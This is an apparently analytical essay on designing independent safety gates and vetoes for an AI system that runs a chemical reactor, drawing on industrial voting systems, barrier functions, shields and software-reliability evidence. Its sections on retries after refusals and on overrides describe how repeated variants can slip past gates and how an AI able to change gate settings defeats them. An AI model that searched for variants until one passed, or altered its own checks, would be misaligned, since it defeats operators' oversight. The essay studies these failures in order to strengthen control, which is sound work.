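Process plants have long used voting in automatic shutdown systems. Engineers write the rule as "MooN", where M of the N devices must call for a shutdown, so 1oo3 is any-gate veto and 2oo3 is two-of-three voting. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of a gas line with three pressure sensors and two shutdown valves. The system shuts down when two of the three sensors report that the pressure has reached 48 bar, and either valve can stop the flow alone.

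According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a MooN system still shuts down in an emergency if up to N − M devices fail to respond, and it keeps running if up to M − 1 devices raise a false alarm. A 1oo3 system therefore tolerates two missed alarms but no false ones, and a 2oo3 system tolerates one of each. According to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, 2oo2 reduces false shutdowns compared with a single device but doubles the chance of failing to shut down when necessary.

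Shared causes also limit how well voting prevents false alarms. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which one sensor raises false alarms, $\tau$ the average time that a faulty sensor stays out of order, and $\beta$ the share of false alarms with a common cause. Ye gives the rate of false shutdowns for a 2oo3 system as

$$6(1-\beta)^2\lambda^2\tau + \beta\lambda$$

and for a 1oo3 system as $3\lambda$. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm once in ten years, a repair takes a day, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The 1oo3 system shuts down needlessly about every three years and the 2oo3 system about every 99 years. Nearly all of the 2oo3 system's false shutdowns come from the shared term $\beta\lambda$. Lundteigen and Rausand mention sunlight that a detector mistakes for a fire, and the same reflection could fool several detectors at once.

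False shutdowns can be dangerous too. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that wrongly closing the outlet valve of a separator (a vessel that splits oil, gas and water) may create a hazard, and that restarting a plant carries extra risk. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false shutdowns for each safety function. A developer of AI gates could set a similar limit on false vetoes before choosing a voting rule.

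Three sensors on one pipe measure the same pressure, so if one reading differs from the other two, that sensor is probably faulty. AI gates that use different knowledge can reach different decisions because one detects something that the others can't, as the filter did with the 205 °C schedule. A plant can therefore use two-of-three voting among sensors that measure the same quantity and let any single gate veto a decision when the gates check for different dangers.

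### When the vetoes leave no permitted action

Letting any gate veto a command makes sense only if blocking is safe. It is safe before a batch starts, but it may not be once the mixture is reacting, because the reaction continues whether or not the plant accepts a new command.

Let $A_i(x)$ be the set of actions that gate $i$ allows when the plant is in state $x$. Under any-gate veto, the plant may take only the actions in all of these sets:

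$$A(x) = A_1(x) \cap A_2(x) \cap \dots \cap A_n(x)$$

This intersection can be empty even if every gate allows something.

Suppose the reactor has a glass lining that cracks if it cools too fast. The mixture is heating up, and the cooling valve is 30% open. A temperature gate requires the valve to be at least 60% open, because anything less will let the reaction run away. A lining gate allows at most 40%, because anything more will crack the glass. Both limits are correct, but no valve setting satisfies both. Doing nothing leaves the valve at 30%, which the temperature gate also forbids.

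Each gate had approved the earlier steps because its calculation, which did not include the other gate, showed that a remedy for its own hazard was still available. The temperature gate's remedy was to open the valve wide, and the lining gate's was to keep it nearly closed.

Control engineers have studied this problem with barrier functions. A barrier function assigns a number to each state, and a filter allows only controls that keep the number from crossing a safety limit. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives an example that amounts to a vehicle driving into a corner. The walls meet at a right angle, the corner is 0.25 metres ahead, and the vehicle moves towards it at 1 m/s. It can accelerate by at most 1 m/s² forwards or backwards and 1 m/s² sideways. Braking alone takes 0.5 metres, which is too far. The vehicle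 could barely avoid the left wall by braking and swerving right, or the right wall by braking and swerving left. Each wall's barrier therefore permits a control, but no control satisfies both, and the vehicle hits the corner.

Such conflicts can be common in crowded places. In *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) simulated a warehouse where robots had to keep their distance from each other and from people who ignored them. They showed that once three robots interact, rules that are sound for each pair can permit states from which a collision is unavoidable. Depending on the scenario, their filter failed to maintain a required distance in 20% to 70% of episodes, each time after a conflict between rules that a robot could have satisfied individually. Most violations were partial, with a median deepest intrusion of 10%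 to 17% of the required distance. The warehouse was a hard test, but the results show that checking each rule separately is not enough.

### Making the vetoes compatible

The most dependable remedy is a common fallback, an action that every gate accepts and keeps the plant safe. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026), an automatic system assists a human operator under three constraints. Giving no assistance satisfies all three, so the filter always has a permitted action. A running reactor needs a more active fallback, such as stopping the flow of ingredients and opening the cooling valve to 40%. The engineers would have to prove that this prevents a runaway without cracking the lining. Both gates would also have to block any action that takes the reactor to a state where the fallback no longer works.

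Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed a common fallback for a simulated rover that must never hit an obstacle or run out of power. The rover has no map. If it simply stops, it avoids obstacles but can't recharge, and if it heads straight for a power station, something may block the way. The fallback is to retrace its recorded path to the last station it passed. The obstacles don't move, so the path is still clear, and the energy spent on the way out gives a bound on the energy needed to return. The rover turns back when its battery level $B$ satisfies

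$$B \le 2E_{\text{step}} + E_{180} + (1+\epsilon)F$$

Here $E_{\text{step}}$ is the most energy the rover can use before the next decision, $E_{180}$ is the energy it needs to turn round, $F$ is the energy it has used since the last station, and $\epsilon$ allows for errors in retracing the path. The first term counts $E_{\text{step}}$ twice because the rover may go forward one more step and then have to return.

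In one simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left. Phan and colleagues had set $\epsilon$ to zero because the simulation contained no errors. A real rover with so little margin could be stranded if its energy model were slightly wrong or an obstacle moved into the path behind it.

The rover also shows why components need contracts with each other. One component, the planner, chooses destinations, and another steers. A separate monitor and fallback for each isn't enough, because the decision to recharge is safe only if the steering component reaches the station within the energy budget. Phan and colleagues therefore give each component a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees. The steering component guarantees that it will stay within the budget whenever the planner switches to recharging. The normal steering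 controller can't ensure this, so a hard-wired signal switches both components to their fallbacks together.

At the reactor, the lining gate could guarantee that it will always allow the valve to open to 40%, and the temperature gate could assume no more cooling than that. The temperature gate would then veto earlier, while a 40% opening still provided enough cooling. But the contract makes the gates less independent. If someone later lowered the lining gate's limit to 35% without updating the temperature gate, the temperature gate's safety proof would no longer hold.

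Breeden and Panagou propose a similar remedy for barrier functions. Designers calculate each barrier as if the vehicle had less control than it really has, which leaves some control available to satisfy the others. In the corner example, if each barrier may rely on only half of the vehicle's acceleration in each direction, both barriers require the vehicle to start slowing 0.5 metres from the corner, where braking alone satisfies both. The vehicle must stay further from corners, but it no longer gets trapped. This method works directly only when the controls that satisfy one barrier do not make another harder to satisfy. For other cases, Breeden and Panagou give an algorithm that searches for the remaining conflict states and excludes them.

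Developers can also search for conflicts before a system goes into service. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) treats this as checking whether every state in a region has at least one control that satisfies all the constraints. A stricter version requires a margin, so that small errors don't create a conflict. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) shows how to certify such a region in advance for systems with linear dynamics. These tests rely on a model of how the plant responds to each control. If developers use the same world model here and it omits one of the plant's responses, they could miss a conflict as well as a danger.

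The last resort is to rank the constraints and break the least important one. At the reactor, the temperature gate would outrank the lining gate, because a cracked lining is expensive but a burst vessel kills people. Many filters similarly use slack variables, which let the software violate a constraint at a penalty. As *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains, slack ensures that the software always finds a control, but that control may be unsafe.

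The right ranking is not always obvious. Hobbs and colleagues report that the requirements for Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, were, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot and to prevent collisions. The system therefore does not activate during landings or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. They acknowledge that this order seems counter-intuitive but say it was critical to the system's acceptance.

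### Why merging permissions can be unsafe

One way to resolve a deadlock is to allow any action that at least one gate approves. Research on shields, which are gates that restrict a learning agent to provably safe actions, shows when this works.

A single shield can be built so that it never blocks every action, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proves for its own shields. But a shield that only rules out bad states may block everything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) points out this problem and avoids it by also requiring that the agent be able to reach its goal.

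If two shields are correct and enforce the same absolute rule, such as "never enter this room", a developer can safely allow whatever either one allows. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines the most permissive shield for a rule as the union of all the correct ones. Taking the union doesn't help with the temperature and lining gates, because they enforce different rules. It also doesn't help when a gate may be wrong, which is the reason for having several.

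Merging the permissions of correct shields can still break a rule that limits a probability. Suppose the total risk during a batch must stay below 1%. One shield allows a shortcut early in the batch with a 0.6% risk, and another allows a different shortcut later with the same risk. Either shortcut is acceptable alone, but a batch that takes both has a risk of about 1.2%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore adds a permission only if the combined shield still passes a safety check. The result depends on the order in which the developer adds permissions, because the first shortcut uses up most of the allowed risk and leaves too little for the second.

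### Retries after a refusal

After a refusal, the AI system may propose the same plan with small changes. If each variant of a dangerous plan has an independent 1% chance of passing a gate, the chance that at least one of 100 variants passes is about 63%. Three such independent gates with any-gate veto reduce this to 0.01%, but a million variants would bring it back to about 63%. This can happen even if the AI system intends no harm, because any search that continues until something passes will tend to find the gates' errors.

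A gate's misses on variants of one plan are usually not independent, because the variants tend to be difficult for the same reason. In the earlier example of Eckhardt and Lee's model, a gate missed 0.1% of easy cases and 9.1% of difficult ones. If 100 variants are all as difficult as the original plan, at least one gets past the gate for about 10% of easy plans and nearly all difficult ones. The average across all plans is 19%, compared with 63% if the misses were independent, but the gate offers almost no protection against the difficult plans.

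Retries also make an approval less trustworthy. Suppose the AI system generates 10,000 variants, of which 9,900 are dangerous and 100 are safe. A gate that misses 1% of dangerous actions and falsely vetoes 2% of safe ones passes 99 of the dangerous variants and 98 of the safe ones, so about half of the approved variants are dangerous. If half of the 10,000 variants had been safe, a gate with the same error rates would have approved a set in which only about 1% were dangerous.

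The plant can limit retries. Allowing three attempts instead of 100 reduces the chance that a dangerous plan passes from 63% to about 3%. After the last refusal, the plant could run a schedule that it has already used safely. It can also record refusals, so that refusing one plan also blocks close variants until somebody has examined the reason.

Both remedies make false vetoes more harmful, because they also stop the AI system from correcting an honest mistake. A memory of refusals requires a definition of "close". If the definition is too narrow, a small change to a refused schedule is enough to avoid the block, and if it is too broad, one false veto can rule out many similar schedules that are safe.

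### Who can lift a veto

False vetoes create pressure to let somebody overrule the gates. Suppose the three automatic gates send every veto to the engineer, who can overrule it. Together they veto 99.9999% of dangerous actions. If she wrongly approves 1% of these, about 1% of all dangerous actions go ahead, the same share as if she were the only gate. If she refused only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about 86% would go ahead.

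Anyone who can lift a veto is part of the arbiter, so a developer has to include that person's errors in the plant's miss rate. This includes a manager who can order the engineer to approve, a technician who can put a gate into maintenance mode, and anyone who can edit the filter's rules. If the AI system can change a gate's settings, the gate can't be relied on to protect against it.

Some overrides are still worth having. Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS manoeuvre, reduce the safety margin for low flying or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system. The override did no harm in the Arizona incident because the pilot had lost consciousness and couldn't use it. Auto GCAS offers less protection when a pilot is awake and confident but wrong about his height, because he can override it.

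The false-veto rate can affect safety as well as production, because false alarms encourage people to use overrides. In a study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Ye warns that operators may likewise bypass industrial shutdown systems, temporarily or permanently, after too many false trips. A trip that misses 1% of dangerous actions while it is on, but is off 5% of the time, misses about 6% overall.

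A safer override lifts one veto for one action, leaves the other gates in force, and requires evidence that addresses the reason for the veto. If the filter blocks the 205 °C schedule because nobody has tested that temperature, a new laboratory test could justify lifting the veto. If the engineer lifts it because the world model forecasts a safe pressure, the forecast has in effect overridden the filter, and a wrong forecast is again enough to burst the vessel.

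## How much protection a safeguard may be credited with

The developer of a real plant would have to justify the reactor example's assumption that the trip misses only one dangerous action in 100. A sceptical regulator could object that the developer has only replaced an unproven claim about the world model with an unproven claim about the trip.

### Does the burden of proof only move?

The objection rests on three premises:

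1. A safeguard reduces the model's power over actions only as far as somebody can show that it works when the model is wrong.
2. Showing this is as hard as showing that the model is right.
3. A developer who can't supply the evidence for the model can't supply it for the safeguard either.

The regulator is right that a safeguard should get credit only if there is evidence that it works when the model fails. Without that evidence for the trip, the prudent value of $I$ is still 1.

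Evidence for the trip may be easier to get than evidence for the model. A trip relies on a few simple assumptions, which are easier to check than a full model of the reactor. Engineers can test much of the trip without heating anything, by sending it a false temperature signal and checking that the quench valve opens. But testing the model's forecast for 205 °C requires running the reaction at 205 °C. A developer can therefore have good evidence for the trip and almost none for the model.

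But the false signal doesn't show that the quench would stop a real runaway or that the engineers chose the right temperature. The developer still needs a way to decide how much protection to credit to the trip.

### How process plants assign credit

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the filling did not work. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, later reviewed how companies assess such switches. Its *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* quotes a joint task group of industry and regulators, which advised working out how reliable a protective system must be before installing it.

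The group proposed doing this with layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, as Chambers and Pearson (2011) explain in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*. Guidance on the method forms an appendix to the final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. An analyst estimates how often something starts the sequence leading to an accident, then multiplies by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed:

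$$f = f_0 \times \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 \times \dots$$

Here $f_0$ is the yearly frequency of the initiating event, and PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes how analysts can also work backwards from a target frequency, calculating the risk reduction they need and converting it into a PFD for a new safety system.

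At the reactor, the world-model check wrongly approves 0.1 dangerous actions a year, so $f_0$ is 0.1 per year. If the company will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years, the remaining layers together may fail at most one time in 1,000. The trip alone fails one time in 100, so the plant needs another layer that fails at most one time in ten, such as a rupture disk with a low enough setting. If the cooling pump also breaks down once every ten years, and this is equally dangerous, $f_0$ doubles and the layers may fail at most one time in 2,000, a stricter limit that a developer who analysed only the AI system's mistakes would miss.

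A safeguard earns credit as an independent protection layer only if it meets four conditions. It must be able to prevent the accident by itself. It must not depend on whatever started the accident sequence or on another credited layer. Its probability of failure must be known, and people must be able to test and audit it. The engineer who sees only the world model's forecast is not independent. The monitor that opens a vent at 300 psi cannot prevent the accident by itself, because it acts too late against the second reaction. Basic LOPA gives such safeguards no credit, which avoids having to estimate how strongly their failures are correlated.

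For automatic safety functions, the general standard IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart IEC 61511 define four safety integrity levels, or SILs. These are the bands for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
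| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The imaginary trip is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so the example didn't assume an exceptionally good one.

An ordinary control system, which runs the plant from minute to minute, gets much less credit. IEC 61511 lets a company claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for it, unless the company built it to the standard's requirements for safety systems. A world-model check is more like complex control software than a trip. If a regulator applied the same cap to it, the developer would have to assume a miss rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the calculated time between bursts would fall from 1,000 years to 100.

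A SIL is also a less certain measure than the table suggests. IEC 61508 recommends stricter development practices for higher levels, but software developed with all of them can still contain a fault. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it astonishing that the standard's users still don't agree on what reliability a company can claim for following a given level's practices. Their earlier paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), shows that even a perfect record proves little. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ past projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is about 92%, assuming the new project resembles the old ones.

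### How far testing can go

Testing gives more direct evidence, but its limits are severe. If a gate misses each dangerous action with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This gives the earlier figures of about 300 tests without a miss for a miss rate of 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. If the gate misses one case, the 1% figure requires about 470 tests instead of 300. Correcting the fault doesn't restore the earlier evidence because the correction may introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. Only another long run without failures can give confidence in the corrected gate.

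Real operation can't supply that many cases. With ten dangerous proposals a year, the plant would take 30 years to collect 300 and 3,000 years to collect 30,000. The trip would be tested even less often, because only one dangerous action in 100 gets past the check and reaches it. A clean record is also easy to overrate. T2 completed 174 production batches without an explosion, but by the same rule this shows only that the chance of an explosion was below about 1.7% per batch.

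Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking how long a system will go on working. For an observer who knows only that it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After ten years without a burst, there is an even chance of another ten years without one, but only a 1% chance of another 1,000 years. Engineers can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours only if they essentially believed it before the testing began.

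Aircraft designers face an extreme form of this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement that a system fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that failure rate, testing one copy until it failed would be expected to take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

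The paper also describes an exception that matters for the reactor. A system that makes decisions rarely, but that engineers can test quickly, needs much less testing time. With one decision a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years shrink to 16 days. A gate at a chemical plant is such a system. If a simulated case takes one second, a developer can run 30,000 in a little over eight hours.

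Testers then have difficulty knowing the right answer in each case. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the oracle, the part of a test that decides whether an output was correct. At the reactor, the oracle would be another model, which might also lack the second reaction. The cases must also occur in the same proportions in the tests as in real use, and those proportions change whenever the AI system learns to propose different schedules.

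Testing two safeguards separately doesn't solve the problem, because it can't establish that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test the programs for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure, even though such failures were 1,000 times as common as they had calculated.

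The regulator's objection is strongest here. Without evidence of independence, the developer has to test the model and safeguard together, which takes as many cases as testing a better model to the same standard. If testing were the only evidence, adding a safeguard would only shift the burden of proof.

### A safeguard that may be perfect

A safeguard simple enough to contain no design faults can be supported by another kind of evidence. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed the argument from the shutdown equipment at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was only that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler,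 and either system can shut down the reactor on its own.

Call a safeguard perfect if it will never miss a dangerous action, however long it runs. Engineers can't be sure that a trip is perfect, but they can estimate the probability that it isn't. Let $p_A$ be the miss rate of the world-model check and $p_B$ the probability that the trip is imperfect. A dangerous action can get past both only if the check misses it and the trip is imperfect, so

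$$P(\text{both miss}) \le P(\text{check misses and trip imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

Unlike multiplying two miss rates, this multiplication is valid even if some actions are difficult for both gates, because whether the trip is perfect doesn't depend on the action. Once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, learning that the check has missed a particular action doesn't change the probability that the trip has a fault. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect trip misses everything the check misses.

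Suppose the check misses 1% of dangerous actions and engineers give the trip a 5% chance of being imperfect. The joint miss rate is then at most $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$. With ten dangerous proposals a year, the vessel bursts at most once every 200 years on average. This is worse than the 1,000 years calculated earlier, but nobody has to show that the check and the trip miss different actions.

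The 5% has to be based on evidence about the trip's design, such as a formal proof of its software, a thorough analysis and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1% and 0.01% credible for highly assured software, though they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the argument to "quasi-perfect" safeguards, whose failure rate is so small that it makes practically no difference.

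The average of 200 years combines a 95% chance that the trip is perfect, and the vessel never bursts because of a wrong approval, with a 5% chance that the trip has a fault, and the vessel could burst every ten years, as if there were no trip. If a company installs the same design at 100 plants, either all of the trips have the fault or none do. The company then faces a 5% chance of up to ten burst vessels a year, which the average does not show.

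### Conditions for the argument

The trip has to stay simple, because every extra function makes it less plausible that the trip is perfect. A single failure disproves perfection, so if a final test reveals a fault, Littlewood and Rushby would require the developer to replace the whole channel instead of correcting the fault and keeping the old estimate. Their calculation leaves out worn or broken hardware, so the developer of the reactor would have to add the probability that the quench valve sticks.

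The check and the trip must also share as little as possible. To allow for what they still share, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability $C$ that one common fault, such as a mistake in the safety requirements, defeats both:

$$P(\text{both miss}) \le C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

In their example, $C$ is 0.00001, the complex channel fails one time in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The result is about 0.00002, and $C$ accounts for half of it. At the reactor, a $C$ of only 0.001 would triple the bound to 0.0015 and shorten the average time between bursts from 200 years to about 67. British assessors often refuse to accept a failure probability below about 0.0001 or 0.00001 for any system, because some doubt about shared causes always remains. Some designs need a lower probability than that. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of a proposed British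 reactor could fail no more than once in a billion demands under its requirements.

The most demanding condition is that the trip must measure a reliable sign of danger. Otherwise, it can respond perfectly to its sensor and still fail to protect the plant. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft was in a series of stalls and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

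Littlewood and Rushby therefore exclude the choice of measurement from the probability of perfection. A temperature reading reveals a runaway better in some batches than in others, so it has a miss rate, which the developer has to estimate from evidence about the reactor. For example, proving the trip's software correct would not have revealed that a limit of 200 °C was slightly too high for the T2 recipe.

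The developer therefore always has something left to prove, but it can be much less than before. Aviation guidelines already allow a similar approach. As Littlewood and Rushby explain, a function that needs the highest level of assurance, Level A, can combine a complex main system built only to Level C with a monitor built to Level A. The developer then does the most demanding work on a small monitor instead of a large system. This doesn't help if the safeguard is a second learned world model. That model is as complex as the first, so nobody could plausibly claim that it is perfect, and the developer again needs evidence that the two rarely miss the same action.

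### How much protection is worth buying

A company can always add another safeguard, so it needs a reason to stop. British regulators use the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that numbers for software reliability are important in showing that a company has reached this point, but that producing them is unlikely to be practical in every case. A company that can produce them but only follows a standard may miss worthwhile improvements.

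Di Francesco, Forrest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, worked through such a calculation for a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They define model risk as the expected cost of using the model, which differs from V&V 40's combination of influence and consequence. An inspector costs £350 per image, repairs cost between £500 and £3,000, and the failure of a weld with the worst defect costs roughly £100,000 on average. They compared three ways of working:

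| True state of the weld | Inspector checks every image | Network alone | Inspector checks only serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous (gas bubbles in the metal) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Weld metal doesn't fill the joint | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

If the three defects are equally common, the mixed method is cheaper than full inspection when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound. When 95% are sound, the mixed method costs about £217 per image and full inspection costs about £425.

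For cracked welds, however, adding the inspector makes the network more expensive. The inspector sees only images that the network has flagged as serious, so he charges for confirming cracks it found and never sees the ones it missed. The same problem would arise at the reactor if the world model chose which schedules the engineer reviews.

The last row shows how the limits of testing add to the expected cost. The network correctly classified all 60 test images of welds that didn't fill the joint, but using it alone is still expected to cost £1,152 more per such weld than full inspection. Nearly all of the difference comes from a chance of about 1.6% that the network would call the next such weld sound. Di Francesco and colleagues' statistical method includes this chance because 60 correct classifications can't rule out an error.

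They also calculated the value of further testing. For 100 welds with this defect, removing all uncertainty about the network's error rates would be worth at most £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no likely result would change the choice of method. A developer at the reactor could likewise spend the testing budget on tests whose results might change which safeguards to buy.

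The comparison assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, which favours full inspection. It also requires putting a price on every failure, which is much harder for deaths than for leaking pipes.

At the reactor, the credit given to one safeguard can decide whether the company buys another. Suppose a burst vessel costs £100 million and a second trip costs £300,000 a year. If the company credits the first trip with reducing the risk to one burst in 1,000 years, the remaining expected loss is £100,000 a year, and the second trip costs three times as much as it could save. If the company uses a more cautious figure of one burst in 200 years, the remaining expected loss is £500,000 a year. A second trip that removed nine-tenths of that loss would save £450,000 a year, which is more than it costs. A developer who gives the first trip too much credit could therefore reject a second one that the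 plant needs.

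## Whether guaranteed-safe AI can avoid a sole arbiter

At the reactor, a trip can stop a batch that the world model wrongly approved, because the temperature rises before the vessel bursts. Other harms give no such warning, and a sceptic could use them to argue that guaranteed-safe AI will always have a sole arbiter:

1. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model.
2. A safeguard that doesn't use that model can judge only what it can observe or bound locally.
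3. Some catastrophic harms are delayed, diffuse or irreversible, and nobody can recognise them in time without a broad predictive model.
4. A second broad model will share data and theory with the first.

If all this is true, whether those harms happen depends on the first world model alone. These harms include the ones Dalrymple and colleagues most want to prevent, since they propose guaranteed-safe AI partly out of concern that very capable AI systems could threaten human survival.

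### Guarantees that need no world model

Most guarantees hold only relative to a model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software's code would not make it fail. They did not prove that the landing would succeed or that the computer would not short-circuit. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce a mission's chance of failure only from 50% to 40%.

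The exception is level 5, the top of the scale from 0 to 5 on which Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would bring. Level 5 has no world model, so the specification has to hold in every possible world. A developer can achieve this if the specification covers only what a machine outputs, rather than what the output causes. For example, a DNA synthesiser might be proven never to make any sequence on a fixed list. That guarantee holds whatever the sequences would do in a human body, although it still assumes that the hardware runs the program correctly.

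Experts still have to predict harm when they write the list. But they do it in advance, with time to run experiments and to disagree, and the AI system's proposals can't influence what they list. The guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

### Preventing a harm without recognising it

The sceptic is roughly right about what a safeguard can recognise without a world model, but a safeguard can prevent a harm without recognising it. For example, the filter that vetoed the untested 205 °C schedule didn't need any information about the second reaction.

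A developer can use the same approach elsewhere by permitting only a narrow class of actions that people have already tested or analysed. This causes false vetoes, because many of the untested actions it blocks would have been harmless.

Deliberately pessimistic bounds can also cover more than the word "locally" suggests. A vessel with 10 kilograms of ingredients can't release more energy than the most violent possible reaction among them would. Engineers can estimate that energy, add a margin and build a containment wall to withstand its release all at once. They don't have to predict which schedule the AI system will propose or when the reaction will begin.

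A cap works when harm grows with a quantity that somebody can limit. It doesn't work for things that copy themselves, such as a virus or a computer worm. It also doesn't help much with information, because a one-line message can give away a password.

Developers can also enforce limits in hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues mention chips that provably run only in certain places, stop after a fixed time or obey a remote off switch. None of these needs a forecast of what the AI system will do. But they only restrict where and how long the system runs, so it could still do serious harm within those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

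Some safety specifications are impossible to monitor without a model. Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. A monitor can detect a blackout, but it can't observe whether the blackout would have happened anyway. An independent safeguard therefore needs a simpler rule, such as a minimum voltage, even if that rule sometimes blocks an action that would have helped.

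### Harms that appear late

A delayed harm may become observable if the AI system acts in reversible stages. Suppose it takes $r$ actions a day, each does damage $h$, and the first sign of damage appears after $L$ days. By then the total damage is $rhL$. To keep the total below a tolerable loss $B$, the operator must limit the rate to

$$r \le \frac{B}{hL}$$

If each action could do £1,000 of damage, the first sign of damage takes 30 days to appear and the tolerable loss is £300,000, the AI system may take ten actions a day. If the first sign takes a year, it may take fewer than one a day. The operator needs cautious values for $h$ and $L$ and a measurement that would reveal the damage, but doesn't need to predict whether damage will occur.

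Acting in stages doesn't help if a single action can exceed the tolerable loss, or if the damage continues to grow after the actions stop, as in an epidemic. It also helps little with diffuse harm. If an action makes one person in 10,000 ill, a first stage with 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of making anyone ill. If the operator sees nothing wrong and extends the action to 60 million people, about 6,000 will become ill.

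Dalrymple and colleagues point out that approving an AI system only for a limited period makes verification easier, because the verifier has less behaviour to check. But the system's actions can have consequences after that period ends. A system with permission to act for one hour could order something that causes harm a year later.

The sceptic's claim about late harm therefore applies only to actions that can do intolerable damage at once, start a process that spreads, or cause harm too diffuse for a trial to detect.

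### A second broad model and the option of refusing

For these remaining harms, a second broad model might still help. The evidence on language models and weather models suggests that it would share some of the first model's errors, but it could still catch others. If it caught half of the dangerous actions that the first model missed, it would halve the number of accidents.

A second world model might give real protection, but a developer couldn't justify counting it toward the system's safety without showing that it works. Reactor developers can collect dangerous cases with known outcomes from accident records and sealed test cells. Nobody has a collection of actions that caused global catastrophes, and the builders of both models would have learned from the same history, which contains none.

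The remaining option is to refuse any action that independent safeguards don't fully cover. The operator lists the catastrophic harms, and an action goes ahead only if each listed harm has at least one safeguard that would prevent it even if the world model were wrong. The world model must not decide which actions meet this condition, because it would then regain the influence that the rule is meant to remove.

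Under this rule, the sceptic's conclusion fails for every harm on the list, because the world model's approval is no longer enough. But the list can be incomplete, as it would have been at T2, so permitting only conditions that people have tested is safer than permitting everything except known dangers.

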